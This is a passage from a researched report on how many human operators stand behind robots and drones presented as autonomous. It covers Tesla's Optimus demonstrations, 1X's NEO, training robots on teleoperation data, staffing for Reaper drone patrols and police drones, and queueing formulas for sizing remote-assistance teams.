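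The robot has to balance itself by making constant small corrections based on what its sensors detect, because a remote operator can't feel it start to tip. A person with a joystick can still decide where the robot goes, so the blog post's conclusion that nobody can teleoperate walking is right only about balance. A company can therefore truthfully say that its robot walks by itself even when a person is steering it.

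Controlling the robot's arms and hands takes the operator's full attention. The operator looks through the robot's cameras and uses both hands to move the robot's hands, so each robot needs its own operator. This lets the operator work from a different place but saves no labour, and by the usual staffing ratio, running one robot this way around the clock would take about five employees.

As with Cruise's cars, an operator can serve several robots only if each one needs help for a small part of the time.

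### Tesla's "We, Robot" event

On 10 October 2024, Tesla held its "We, Robot" event for investors, analysts and fans at a film studio lot near Los Angeles. The main product was the Cybercab, a planned robotaxi, but Optimus, Tesla's prototype humanoid robot, impressed many guests more. The robots walked in, danced, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, mow the lawn and walk the dog. He did not mention human operators on the webcast.

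A few days later Bloomberg reported (reprinted in The Star as *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*) that Tesla staff elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests. Its unnamed sources said the robots walked without outside control. One source said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready. Teleoperation let Tesla show skills it had not yet had time to train.

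Milan Kovac, an engineer on Tesla's Optimus team, confirmed on X that the robots had human help at the event: "Of course they were human assisted to some extent," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*. Neither Kovac nor the reports said how many operators there were, so the staffing ratio can't be calculated from them.

Hubicki and other roboticists did not need the admission, because they recognised teleoperation at once from the way the robots moved their upper bodies. Each robot also had a different voice and answered guests immediately, with matching gestures. But Gene Munster, who manages a growth-investment firm, acknowledged having been "fooled", and the analyst Dan Ives wrote that the robot was potentially much closer to reality than people had thought before the event.

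None of the robots fell over. Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas called the event a demonstration of "degrees of freedom and agility", which fairly describes what a teleoperated robot can prove. Such a demonstration shows that the joints, motors and hands are good enough for the task if the controller is as capable as a person, but it gives very little evidence about whether the company has software that capable. Hubicki complained that the show made Tesla look years further ahead in autonomous control than it was.

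Under the distinctions drawn for Amazon and Presto, this was undisclosed help. Tesla apparently never claimed that the robots were fully autonomous, and the operators did not lie when guests asked. One robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." But Tesla kept the operators out of sight, and guests who didn't ask had no reason to know about them.

A week after the event, Tesla posted a video of Optimus walking around a company building, avoiding people and obstacles using software on its own computer. The blog post described the video's clearer labelling as an improvement, but noted that the setting was controlled, the number of takes was unknown, and the robot did only some of what guests had seen at the event.

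### The fall in Miami

In early December 2025, Tesla had an Optimus robot hand out water bottles at an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". The robot knocked some bottles off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (2025) that people who saw a video of the fall online thought the gesture looked like somebody taking off a virtual-reality headset. They inferred that an operator had removed the headset while the robot was still copying the operator's movements.

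A hidden operator taking off a headset would explain the gesture well, and Tesla had used hidden operators before. But nobody has proved it, and there are at least two other explanations. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and headsets. If a recording continued while a worker took off the headset, a robot trained on it could have learned the gesture and made it without an operator. The robot may also have thrown up its arms in a failed attempt to keep its balance. Tesla's control logs would probably settle the matter, but the company did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment.

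The fall is a little easier to interpret, because software was most likely keeping the robot balanced whether or not a person was controlling its arms.

Musk has denied that people controlled Optimus at other demonstrations. In October 2025, he wrote that a video of the robot practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated". That month an Optimus sparred with the actor Jared Leto at the premiere of *Tron: Ares*, and Musk told investors that "nobody was controlling it".

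Both of Musk's statements could be true of a robot that made few decisions of its own. Engineers can record a person's martial arts routine and train software to make the robot reproduce it without falling. Nobody controls the robot during the show, and the trained software moves its joints, but a person chose every kick beforehand. Handing a bottle to a stranger is harder to script because the robot has to respond to what the stranger does. Musk made his statements before the Miami event, so they are not evidence about it. Tesla has since described its remote robotaxi operators to the US Senate, but in December 2025 it was still unclear whether Optimus relied on human help.

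### 1X's NEO, with the operators disclosed

1X told customers from the start that people would control its home robot, NEO, some of the time. It opened pre-orders in late 2025, charging $20,000 for priority delivery in 2026 or $499 a month for a subscription. According to The Robot Report, NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore NEO had not learned, the owner could book a 1X teleoperator to guide the robot through it.

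Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that at launch, US-based staff whom 1X calls "Experts" would do most of Neo's tasks by teleoperation. The Wall Street Journal tried the robot, found it slow and prone to mistakes, and saw it do nothing autonomously.

Early customers for 1X's NEO humanoid must agree to training sessions in which company staff see their homes through the robot's cameras, according to Particle.news' *1X opens preorders for NEO, a consumer humanoid home robot*. 1X promised some limits, including areas of the home that the robot will not enter and an option to blur people's faces.

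The $499 monthly fee limits how much remote help 1X can afford to provide. If an operator costs $25 an hour including overheads (an assumption), the whole fee would pay for about 20 hours a month, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. An employee who spends 33.75 hours a week at the controls works about 146 hours a month, enough for seven homes at that rate, so ten thousand homes would need nearly 1,400 operators. 1X can keep its operators busy more easily than a robotaxi company can, because customers book a time and chores such as loading the dishwasher can be left until evening.

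1X started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, in 2026 and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In late October, the Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a headset. It is unclear how many robots, if any, had reached private homes by then, so there is no record yet of how often owners call on the operators.

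1X has also announced a "world model", software that it says lets NEO start learning by itself. The company had still not specified which functions would work without a person at launch, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. In July, a video of NEO's new hands showed it screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. Citing a WIRED interview, 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements and controlled others remotely. Like most robotaxi companies, 1X has been open about having operators but much less open about how much they do.

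### Recording the operator to train the robot

Teleoperation also produces training data, which is the main reason a company might accept such poor staffing ratios for a few years. Every session produces a recording of a person doing a task with the robot's own body, and engineers can train software on it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that somebody teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times, a model trains on the results, and the robot can then do the task.

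At each moment the system records the robot's observation *o* (camera images and joint positions) and the operator's command *a*. Training adjusts a model π so that its output π(*o*) is as close as possible to *a* across all the recordings, for example by minimizing the average of (π(*o*) − *a*)². When the robot later works alone, the model receives the live observation and outputs the command the operator would probably have given.

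The trained model can use the same connection as the operator. HOVER's designers say their control software can take instructions from a person in a headset or from a model that interprets images and language, and that it handles balance and the motors in both cases. A company can therefore replace the operator one task at a time without rebuilding the robot.

The method's weakness is that small errors accumulate. If the robot grips a cup slightly too low, the cup tilts, and the operator may never have recorded what to do with a tilted cup. Engineers can have an operator take over when the robot goes wrong, then add the rescue to the training data. The robot then learns from the situations it handles badly and should need fewer rescues later.

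How fast the need for operators falls depends on how quickly robots' success rates improve with more hours of demonstration. There is little published evidence on this. The closest is in *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research institute Epoch AI. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its robots on a set of difficult tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. For most of the tasks, it collected under nine hours of task-specific data, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

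That result covers only one amount of training data, so it doesn't show how quickly failures fall as demonstrations are added. If the failure rate halved each time the hours of demonstration doubled, Physical Intelligence would need about 430 hours per task to get from 52% to 99%, or 11 weeks of full-time recording. If each doubling removed only a tenth of the remaining failures, it would take about 37 doublings, which is more than anybody could record. Both rates are invented. To find the real one, a researcher would have to train the same robot on the same task with, say, one, three, nine and 27 hours of demonstrations and test it after each.

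Companies can reduce the hours of human demonstration by starting from a general model already trained on many other tasks. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute in which a general model adapted to each task matched or beat specialised models on nearly all of them. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. SkildAI claims to have taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of human demonstration, but has released very little footage.

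A robot's success rate limits how many robots one operator can serve, and a rough calculation gives the limit. Suppose a robot tries each task once, and whenever it fails, an operator does the task by teleoperation in the same amount of time. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, each task takes 2 − *p* attempts on average, of which the operator makes 1 − *p*. One operator can then serve at most (2 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) robots.

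| Success rate without an operator | Most robots one operator could serve |
|---|---|
| 0%, full teleoperation | 2 |
| 52% | 3 |
| 75% | 5 |
| 95% | 21 |
| 99% | 101 |

The ratio in the first row is two because the formula assumes that even a robot that always fails makes an attempt before the operator takes over. Without that attempt, the ratio would be one. All the ratios are upper limits, since operators can't be busy every second and somebody has to notice each failure. Some failures, such as a broken glass, also can't be fixed by trying again. The table still shows why a robot that succeeds half the time reduces staffing so little, and why improving from 95 to 99% raises the ratio more than improving from 0 to 95%.

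### What humanoids can do alone at the end of 2026

The best-known result from a real factory came on 10 November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Google DeepMind worked with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik to test the model in Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, succeeding 96% of the time. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

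People had helped train an earlier Apollo for this kind of work. Rocking Robots reported that Mercedes was using teleoperation and augmented reality to pass its production workers' knowledge to the robot and prepare it for autonomous operation. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the new model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line.

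The companies call the project a proof of concept. They did not disclose the number of trials, the task time or the line speed, as the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 are both 96%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 99% in the first case and from about 95 to 97% in the second. It is also unclear what counted as one success. If it was one bracket and a container holds ten, only about two-thirds of the containers would be free of errors (0.96¹⁰ = 0.66). By the formula above, one operator could rescue at most 26 robots at 96%. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse robots already in commercial use at more than 99%.

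Other tasks are still much harder. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of Google DeepMind's success rates for the new model and the one it was compared with. The rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports similarly uneven results for an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, on Apollo. The robot picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time but from the floor only 46% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. Because results differ so much between tasks that a person would find almost identical, a good result on one task is weak evidence about the next.

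General-purpose language models can also direct robots, and newer ones are substantially better at it. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its own tests that language models could not control a humanoid without a controller already trained to move it. The models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly and did much better when they supervised a trained controller. Human operators similarly leave a robot's balance to software. According to *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, language models are also slow between commands. The delay matters little when a robot is tidying a shelf, but a lot when it has to catch something or deal with a moving person.

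Few humanoids do paid work yet. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand are working. Most of the others were for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports this estimate alongside the accounts of Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids for longer than its rivals. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, sold no robots in that time, and had three robots at its main customer.

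### What to ask about a demonstration

Most people will see these robots in videos or on stage, where the company decides what to show.

- **Who or what controls each part of the robot?** The legs, hands and voice can each have a different controller, as at "We, Robot". The blog post on that event recommends that companies label every video "autonomous" or "teleoperated" and keep operators in view at live events. For a stage routine, it is also worth asking whether a person chose the movements in advance.
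- **How many attempts did it take?** A short clip may show the one success in 20 tries. The robot company Figure released an hour of unedited video of its humanoid sorting packages, which is far more informative. Rivière and Denain put its accuracy at about 95% and its speed at a quarter of an average worker's.
- **What happens after a failure?** The robot may notice and try again, call an operator, or wait for somebody in the room to reset the scene. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many unusual situations needed teleoperation. The company DYNA Robotics ran a pair of robot arms for 24 hours without any human intervention, though all they did was fold napkins.
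- **Has the robot seen these objects before?** In Physical Intelligence's key demonstrations, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill carries over to new objects or rooms unless the company shows it.
- **Is the video at normal speed?** Some clips of robots tidying bedrooms run at up to ten times the real speed.

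Unlike a viewer, a buyer can test the robot with objects the company has not seen and cut its wireless connections while it works. A robot with a remote operator would stop or fall back on simple behaviour, and one replaying a routine would probably fumble the unfamiliar objects. The test can be unfair to honest companies whose robots depend on a model that runs on a distant server without a human operator. In that case, the buyer could ask to see the server's records.

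## Military and police drones: people per aircraft

A humanoid robot under teleoperation needs one operator for as long as it works. A large military drone needs two people at the controls and many more people supporting them. The US Air Force never hid this, and its vice chief of staff, General William Fraser, told reporters that such aircraft were unmanned in name only, according to its *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*. But outsiders could learn little about the size of the workforce from the word "unmanned". That size matters here because states already use these machines for surveillance and force.

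The best figures are for the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, propeller-driven aircraft that film the ground for many hours and can carry missiles. A pilot flies the aircraft by satellite from a base such as Creech in Nevada, while a sensor operator works the cameras. The Air Force measures its capacity in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps one aircraft over its assigned area day and night. This usually takes four aircraft, because the other three are in transit, under repair or in use for training.

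### The staff behind one patrol

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that it was "not uncommon" for a patrol to have 170 people supporting it. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, that total included 76 maintainers and 52 analysts for each Predator patrol, while pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15%.

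Two later counts differ in which jobs they include. The jobs in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) add up to 212 people, including 39 in leadership posts. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021), from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives 108 people but leaves out the analysts.

| Staff for one patrol | Defense Science Board, 2012 | The Guardian, 2015 | CSIS, 2021 |
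|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and sensor operators | Under 15% | 28 | 26 |
| Maintainers | 76 | 77 | More than half |
| Video and signals analysts | 52 | 42 | Not counted |
| Leaders, coordinators and others | Not given | 65 | Not given |
| Total | About 170 | 212 | 108 |

CSIS omitted the analysts because their workload depends on how much video an aircraft collects, whether or not it has a pilot on board. That is reasonable for judging whether drones cost more than crewed aircraft, but a government counting the people it depends on would have to include the analysts.

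The Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, needs even more analysts. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* said each patrol took about 260 people, some 160 of them imagery analysts. That leaves about 100 people for all other jobs, fewer than the 108 maintainers the Defense Science Board counted, so the two counts must differ in date or method.

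When Clausen wrote *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* for the Air Force, it was flying 60 Predator and Reaper patrols a day with staff from more than 30 career fields. If each patrol needed 170 people, 60 patrols would need about 10,200. With four aircraft to a patrol, that is roughly 42 people per aircraft.

### Why it takes so many

The Air Force has ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each patrol. That is ten people per seat, twice the roughly five that a civilian control room needs to keep a seat filled around the clock. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that the ratio must cover leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education. CSIS also cites rest requirements and limits on flying time. Divided among ten pilots, the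 168 hours in a week come to about 17 hours each at the controls.

A second crew works near the runway because a signal takes about 540 milliseconds to travel from a ground station to the aircraft and back through a high-orbit satellite, too long for a pilot in Nevada to land by hand. For each patrol, the Air Force sent three more pilots and three more sensor operators abroad to handle take-off and landing by direct radio and to stand by in between. At any one time, four operators were on duty for one aircraft over its target, or 0.25 machines per operator, compared with up to 43 in Waymo's published figures.

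The mechanics also have to be where the aircraft are, and they have a lot of work. The Reaper fleet reached almost 1,500 flying hours per aircraft a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800.

Part of the workforce exists because the military used the drones in ways their designers had not planned for. The Defense Science Board found that planners had expected about 20 reconnaissance patrols, but commanders came to want 85 running around the clock. The Pentagon had rushed aircraft into service that were built to demonstrate remote control, and had given little thought to which tasks a computer could take over. When the systems fell short, the military usually added people.

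Drones did not replace crewed aircraft. According to CSIS, Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in fiscal year 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. Staff costs per hour were much lower than for crewed aircraft, but commanders asked for so many more hours that the number of people did not fall. General Atomics, which makes both drones, helped pay for the CSIS study, though this finding does not favor its products.

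The US Army does a less demanding job with fewer people. Its Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, and its operators steer by pointing and clicking. Norton counts 128 people, including maintainers, in a company with 10 to 12 aircraft. At four aircraft per patrol, that would be 43 to 51 people, less than half the Air Force's 108. But the Army company does not promise continuous coverage and deploys as a whole instead of rotating its people, and contractors do some of the Army's drone maintenance.

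### Too few pilots

The Air Force struggled to fill these jobs. In September 2019, 20% of its drone pilot posts and 28% of its sensor operator posts were empty, according to CSIS. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the service had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets. In the five fiscal years to 2019, the Air Force met its intake target for drone pilots once and never met its target for sensor operators, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020).

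Keeping people was just as hard. The Air Force's Air Combat Command expected to replace 30% of its drone pilots every year, or about four of the 13 behind each patrol. GAO listed shift work and the intensity of operations among the causes of strain. Crews fight a war during their shift and then go home, and for years they had no regular break from combat in which to train or rest. In 2017 the Air Force adopted a policy to give them one, but needed more crews to carry it out.

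The Air Force filled gaps by temporarily borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft, who made up 37% of those in drone pilot posts in March 2016, according to GAO. It also hired contractors to fly some government-owned Reapers. An earlier GAO report, as described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the Air Force had left out some of the units' tasks when it set their staffing levels, so even full units could be short of people.

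### One crew for several aircraft

One way to use fewer people per aircraft was to let each pilot fly more than one drone. The Air Force had a system for this in combat by 2006. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes one pilot controlling up to four Predators, actively working one target while the other three aircraft flew near stationary targets. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight.

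Three years later the Air Force expected this to reduce the number of pilots it needed. *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), a briefing by the general in charge of Air Force intelligence, forecast that 50 patrols would need 570 pilots in 2011, 250 in 2012 and eventually 150. The last figure assumed that half the patrols would fly themselves while a few people monitored them. The briefing's model was a container port where one operator ran six cranes, which had each needed four operators before.

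The forecast was badly wrong. Norton still counted ten pilots per patrol in 2016, and so did CSIS in 2021. CSIS attributes the ratio partly to the military's wish to keep at least one pilot and one sensor operator in control of every aircraft at all times. The 2006 arrangement also had a weakness that a port does not have. It worked when a pilot had one busy aircraft and three quiet ones, but Norton notes that a single flight could switch from collecting intelligence to protecting a convoy to supporting troops with weapons. If two aircraft became busy at once, the pilot would have had to neglect one of them.

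The idea of one crew flying several drones returned in a more cautious form. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that on 6 December 2023 a pilot and a sensor operator in New Mexico flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. They changed the aircraft's circling patterns and altitude, while the usual control stations handled take-off and landing. General Atomics has also shown one pilot controlling several Reapers, but UAS Vision describes that system as meant for transit flights and routine surveillance.

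| Arrangement | Aircraft | People at the controls | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crew | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Multi-aircraft control, 2006 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Test flight, December 2023 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Even if the 2023 ratio worked all day in combat, it would reduce staffing by only about 8%. The number of pilots and sensor operators who fly a patrol from the United States would fall from 20 to about seven, a reduction of about 13 people out of 170.

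Automatic take-off and landing would save a few more people. Nieberg (2026), in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*, reports that a squadron at Creech now has Reapers that take off and land automatically while crews supervise by satellite from anywhere. If this removed all six operators near the runway, the two changes together would save 19 people, or 11%. Most of the rest are mechanics and analysts, whom neither change would replace.

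### Small drones

Small drones need far fewer people for each aircraft, but their crews seldom fly more than one at a time. For example, Norton reports that a US Army infantry brigade has 60 hand-launched Ravens, 20 two-person teams and 45 trained people in all, or 1.3 Ravens for each trained person. If every team flew one of its three aircraft, though, 40 operators would have 20 in the air, or 0.5 aircraft per operator, the same as a standard Reaper crew.

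The war in Ukraine has made this difference much larger, because crews there use up large numbers of cheap drones. A typical crew has two to four people. One flies, and the others navigate, watch a second video feed or prepare the next aircraft. A crew may use a dozen drones in a day, but if it flies them one after another, it has only 0.25 to 0.5 machines per operator. Drones that don't come back need no servicing, so much of the support work moves from the airfield to workshops and factories. Large purchases of drones are therefore weak evidence that an army needs few people to use them.

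Police drones have followed a similar path on a smaller scale. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a police department keeps drones on rooftops or in docking stations and sends one to an emergency call, often ahead of the officers. Chula Vista in California started an early programme in 2018, using two people for one small drone. A pilot at police headquarters flew it by video, while a second person on the roof, much like the Air Force's separate runway crew, launched it and watched the sky for other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since let departments do without the rooftop observer when they have another way to detect aircraft.

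The FAA's 2016 rules for small drones also bar a pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. But a police department can increase its number of drones per pilot without a waiver, because its drones spend most of the day in their docks. For example, a city with ten docked drones and one pilot on duty could send them out one at a time to 30 calls a day, for 15 minutes each. The drones would fly for 7.5 hours in total, so the pilot would be busy for less than a third of the day.

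By the usual cover factor, staffing that one seat still takes about five employees. Permission for one pilot to fly several drones would help mainly when two or three calls come in together. It would matter much more to a government that wanted drones overhead all day, since every drone would need attention at once.

A police drone pilot also does the analyst's job. Software can fly the drone to an address, which leaves the pilot free to watch the video and tell officers what is happening. The officers then decide what to do, including whether to use force.

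### Flying, watching and deciding

Flying has been easier to automate than drone crews' other work. The Army's Gray Eagle landed itself while the Air Force was still sending pilots abroad to land Predators by hand. The Defense Science Board estimated that automatic take-off and landing could save 30% of the cost of operating the Predator. Much of the delay came from habit and policy. The Air Force modelled its drone squadrons on its crewed ones, and trained each Predator crew member for ten months, compared with three in the Army.

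The number of people needed to interpret the video has been harder to reduce. According to the Defense Science Board, the military needed 30% more analysts to handle the extra data the Predator collected, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. *Balancing Act*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Michael Donley, then Secretary of the Air Force, limited the fleet to 65 patrols partly because the sensors were collecting far more than analysts could use.

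Object-recognition software ought to reduce this work, and the Pentagon has applied it to drone video since starting Project Maven in 2017. Public staffing totals give only weak evidence that it has cut jobs. In September 2023 Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that a single Reaper patrol took "over 150 personnel". The 2012 total was 170, including 52 analysts, so replacing all the analysts with software would have left about 118. A smaller cut is possible, but the later total has no breakdown and the two totals may not count the same jobs.

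Models that interpret images have improved greatly since 2023, and the number of analysts may have fallen. A count of analysts per patrol in 2026, made in the same way as the 2012 count, would show whether it has. The number could also stay the same, because so much video goes unwatched that commanders may use the software to examine more of it, much as they used cheaper flying hours to fly more. Lieutenant General Steven Kwast wanted both benefits, "more ISR for less people, for less money", in *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018). ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

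People have also stayed at the controls because officials want them there for decisions to use force. The Defense Science Board was enthusiastic about automation but called it essential to keep a person in the loop for releasing weapons. In 2015 Otto, an Air Force general, raised the idea of a one-person drone crew but said two people might still be needed at times. The journalist Whittle told The World (2015) that a strike might be one of those times.

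Norton made a similar distinction when looking for savings. Government civilians could take over launching, landing and moving the aircraft between areas, which would save about $94 million over the Pentagon's five-year budget plan and let uniformed crews concentrate on combat.

The people who decide on strikes are a small part of the 170, and they are there more because of rules than because of technical limits. A government could drop those rules quickly, but it would still need the mechanics and, for now, probably many of the analysts.

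## Staffing when many machines ask for help at once

The Air Force's plan for one pilot to manage four Predators worked only while three of them needed little attention. Every fleet in which one person helps many machines similarly depends on most of the machines not needing help at any given time. A company that knows how much help its machines need can use simple formulas to calculate how many operators to have on duty. But these formulas assume that machines request help at unrelated times, and a storm or a power cut can cause hundreds of requests within minutes.

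### Fan-out

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. They compared the time an operator spends on a robot (interaction time) with the time the robot can then work acceptably without attention (neglect time):

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

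A machine that needs two minutes of help an hour has an interaction time of 2 minutes and a neglect time of 58, so its fan-out is 60 ÷ 2, or 30. One operator could serve at most 30 such machines, and only by moving from one to the next without a break.

The length of each request matters as much as the request rate. A machine that asks 12 ten-second questions an hour needs two minutes of a person's time, the same as a machine that asks one two-minute question. So even if Waymo had given Senator Markey its request rate, he could not have worked out its staffing without also knowing how long requests took.

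Each operator can handle very few machines when a person does all the driving. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated Dutch lorries with remote drivers, who could switch to another lorry only while theirs was loading or unloading. The fleet needed at most 0.6 drivers per lorry to run without delays, and as few as 0.4 if small delays were acceptable, which is about 1.7 to 2.5 lorries per driver.

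### Spare operators

A fleet of 1,000 machines that each need two minutes of help an hour creates 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 33.3 operators constantly busy. With 33 operators, the queue would keep growing. With 34, the queue would be stable but waits would be very long, because requests arrive unevenly and an operator who is idle at 9:00 cannot save that time for a rush at 9:10.

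The Erlang C formula, used above to check Cruise's figures, gives the probability that a request has to wait. If A is the average work measured in operators and N is the number of operators on duty, then

P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X), where X = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

With 34 operators, about 87% of requests would wait, for an average of three minutes. With 40 operators, 19% would wait, for an average of 18 seconds. These figures apply if each machine makes one request an hour and requests vary in length about as much as phone calls do.

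The square-root rule is a shortcut. When requests are independent, the number of machines that need help at any moment varies around its average A with a standard deviation of √A. Adding one standard deviation as a margin gives

operators on duty ≈ A + √A

For 1,000 machines, that is 33.3 + 5.8 = 39.1, or 40 people after rounding up. A more cautious company could double the margin of 5.8 and have 45 people on duty.

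| Machines | Average work, in operators | Margin | Operators on duty | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 6 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 5.8 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 333.3 | 18.3 | 352 | 28 |

Large fleets need proportionately fewer operators because the margin grows more slowly than the work. Ten companies with 1,000 machines each would need 400 operators on duty in total. A single company with all 10,000 machines would need 352, so at five employees per seat it would employ about 240 fewer people. But the number of machines per operator can never exceed the fan-out of 30, so a fleet gets most of this benefit by the time it has 1,000 machines.

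### How busy an operator can be

The 352 operators in the last row would be helping a machine 95% of the time, and people probably can't work well at that pace. In an experiment published in 2007 by the engineers Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirected simulated missiles in flight. They coped with eight or 12 missiles but did markedly worse with 16. Their performance also fell once they were busy more than about 70% of the time.

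At 70%, each operator can cover at most 21 machines instead of 30. A fleet of 1,000 would need 48 operators instead of 40, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 477 instead of 352. Above about 160 machines, the 70% limit requires more operators than the square-root rule does, so further growth no longer increases the number of machines per operator. The right limit for robotaxi assistants may be different, since confirming that a lane is clear is easier than planning a missile's route. But any limit well below 100% removes much of the advantage of a very large fleet.

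Switching between machines also takes time. An assistant who opens a request has to understand a street they were not watching before they can answer. In an example Madadi and colleagues use to explain their simulation, a remote driver needs two minutes to take over each lorry. That delay hardly matters before an hour's drive, but it would be far too long for a request that takes ten seconds to answer.

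Switching between machines takes up a larger share of an operator's time when requests are short. If each machine makes one two-minute request an hour and the operator needs 15 seconds to get oriented, the fan-out falls from 30 to 27. If the same two minutes of help are split into eight 15-second questions, the operator spends four minutes an hour on each machine and the fan-out falls to 15. A company that splits its assistants' work into quick questions therefore gains less than the short answers suggest.

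Too little work causes a different problem, because people watching for occasional events miss more of them over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move in steps around a dial and had to notice when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. This decline matters most for people who continuously monitor machines, and less for robotaxi assistants, who get an alert when a car needs them.

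According to McNamara's letter for Waymo, the company assesses its agents for cognitive overload and lets them log out when they are tired, and its software stops sending them requests until they return. Each agent who logs out during a busy period leaves more work for the others, so the company needs enough spare agents to cover breaks as well as uneven demand.

### When requests are not independent

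The square-root rule works because machines normally need help independently of one another, so random peaks and lulls largely cancel out across a big fleet. A shared cause makes requests arrive together. It may come from outside the fleet, such as flooding or a road closure, or from inside it, such as a faulty software update that reaches every machine on the same night.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 machines ask for help at once, and each needs two minutes. That is 400 minutes of work, so 40 operators would need ten minutes to clear it if no other requests arrived. But the rest of the fleet still needs help at the usual rate, which takes up most of the operators' time, so clearing the queue takes about 35 minutes.

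The table extends this calculation, assuming that once an operator has helped a machine, it goes back to work and requests help at its usual rate.

| Fleet | Operators on duty | Machines asking at once | Minutes until nobody is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 200 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 352 | 2,000 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 352 | 200 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 200 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 477 | 2,000 | 20 |

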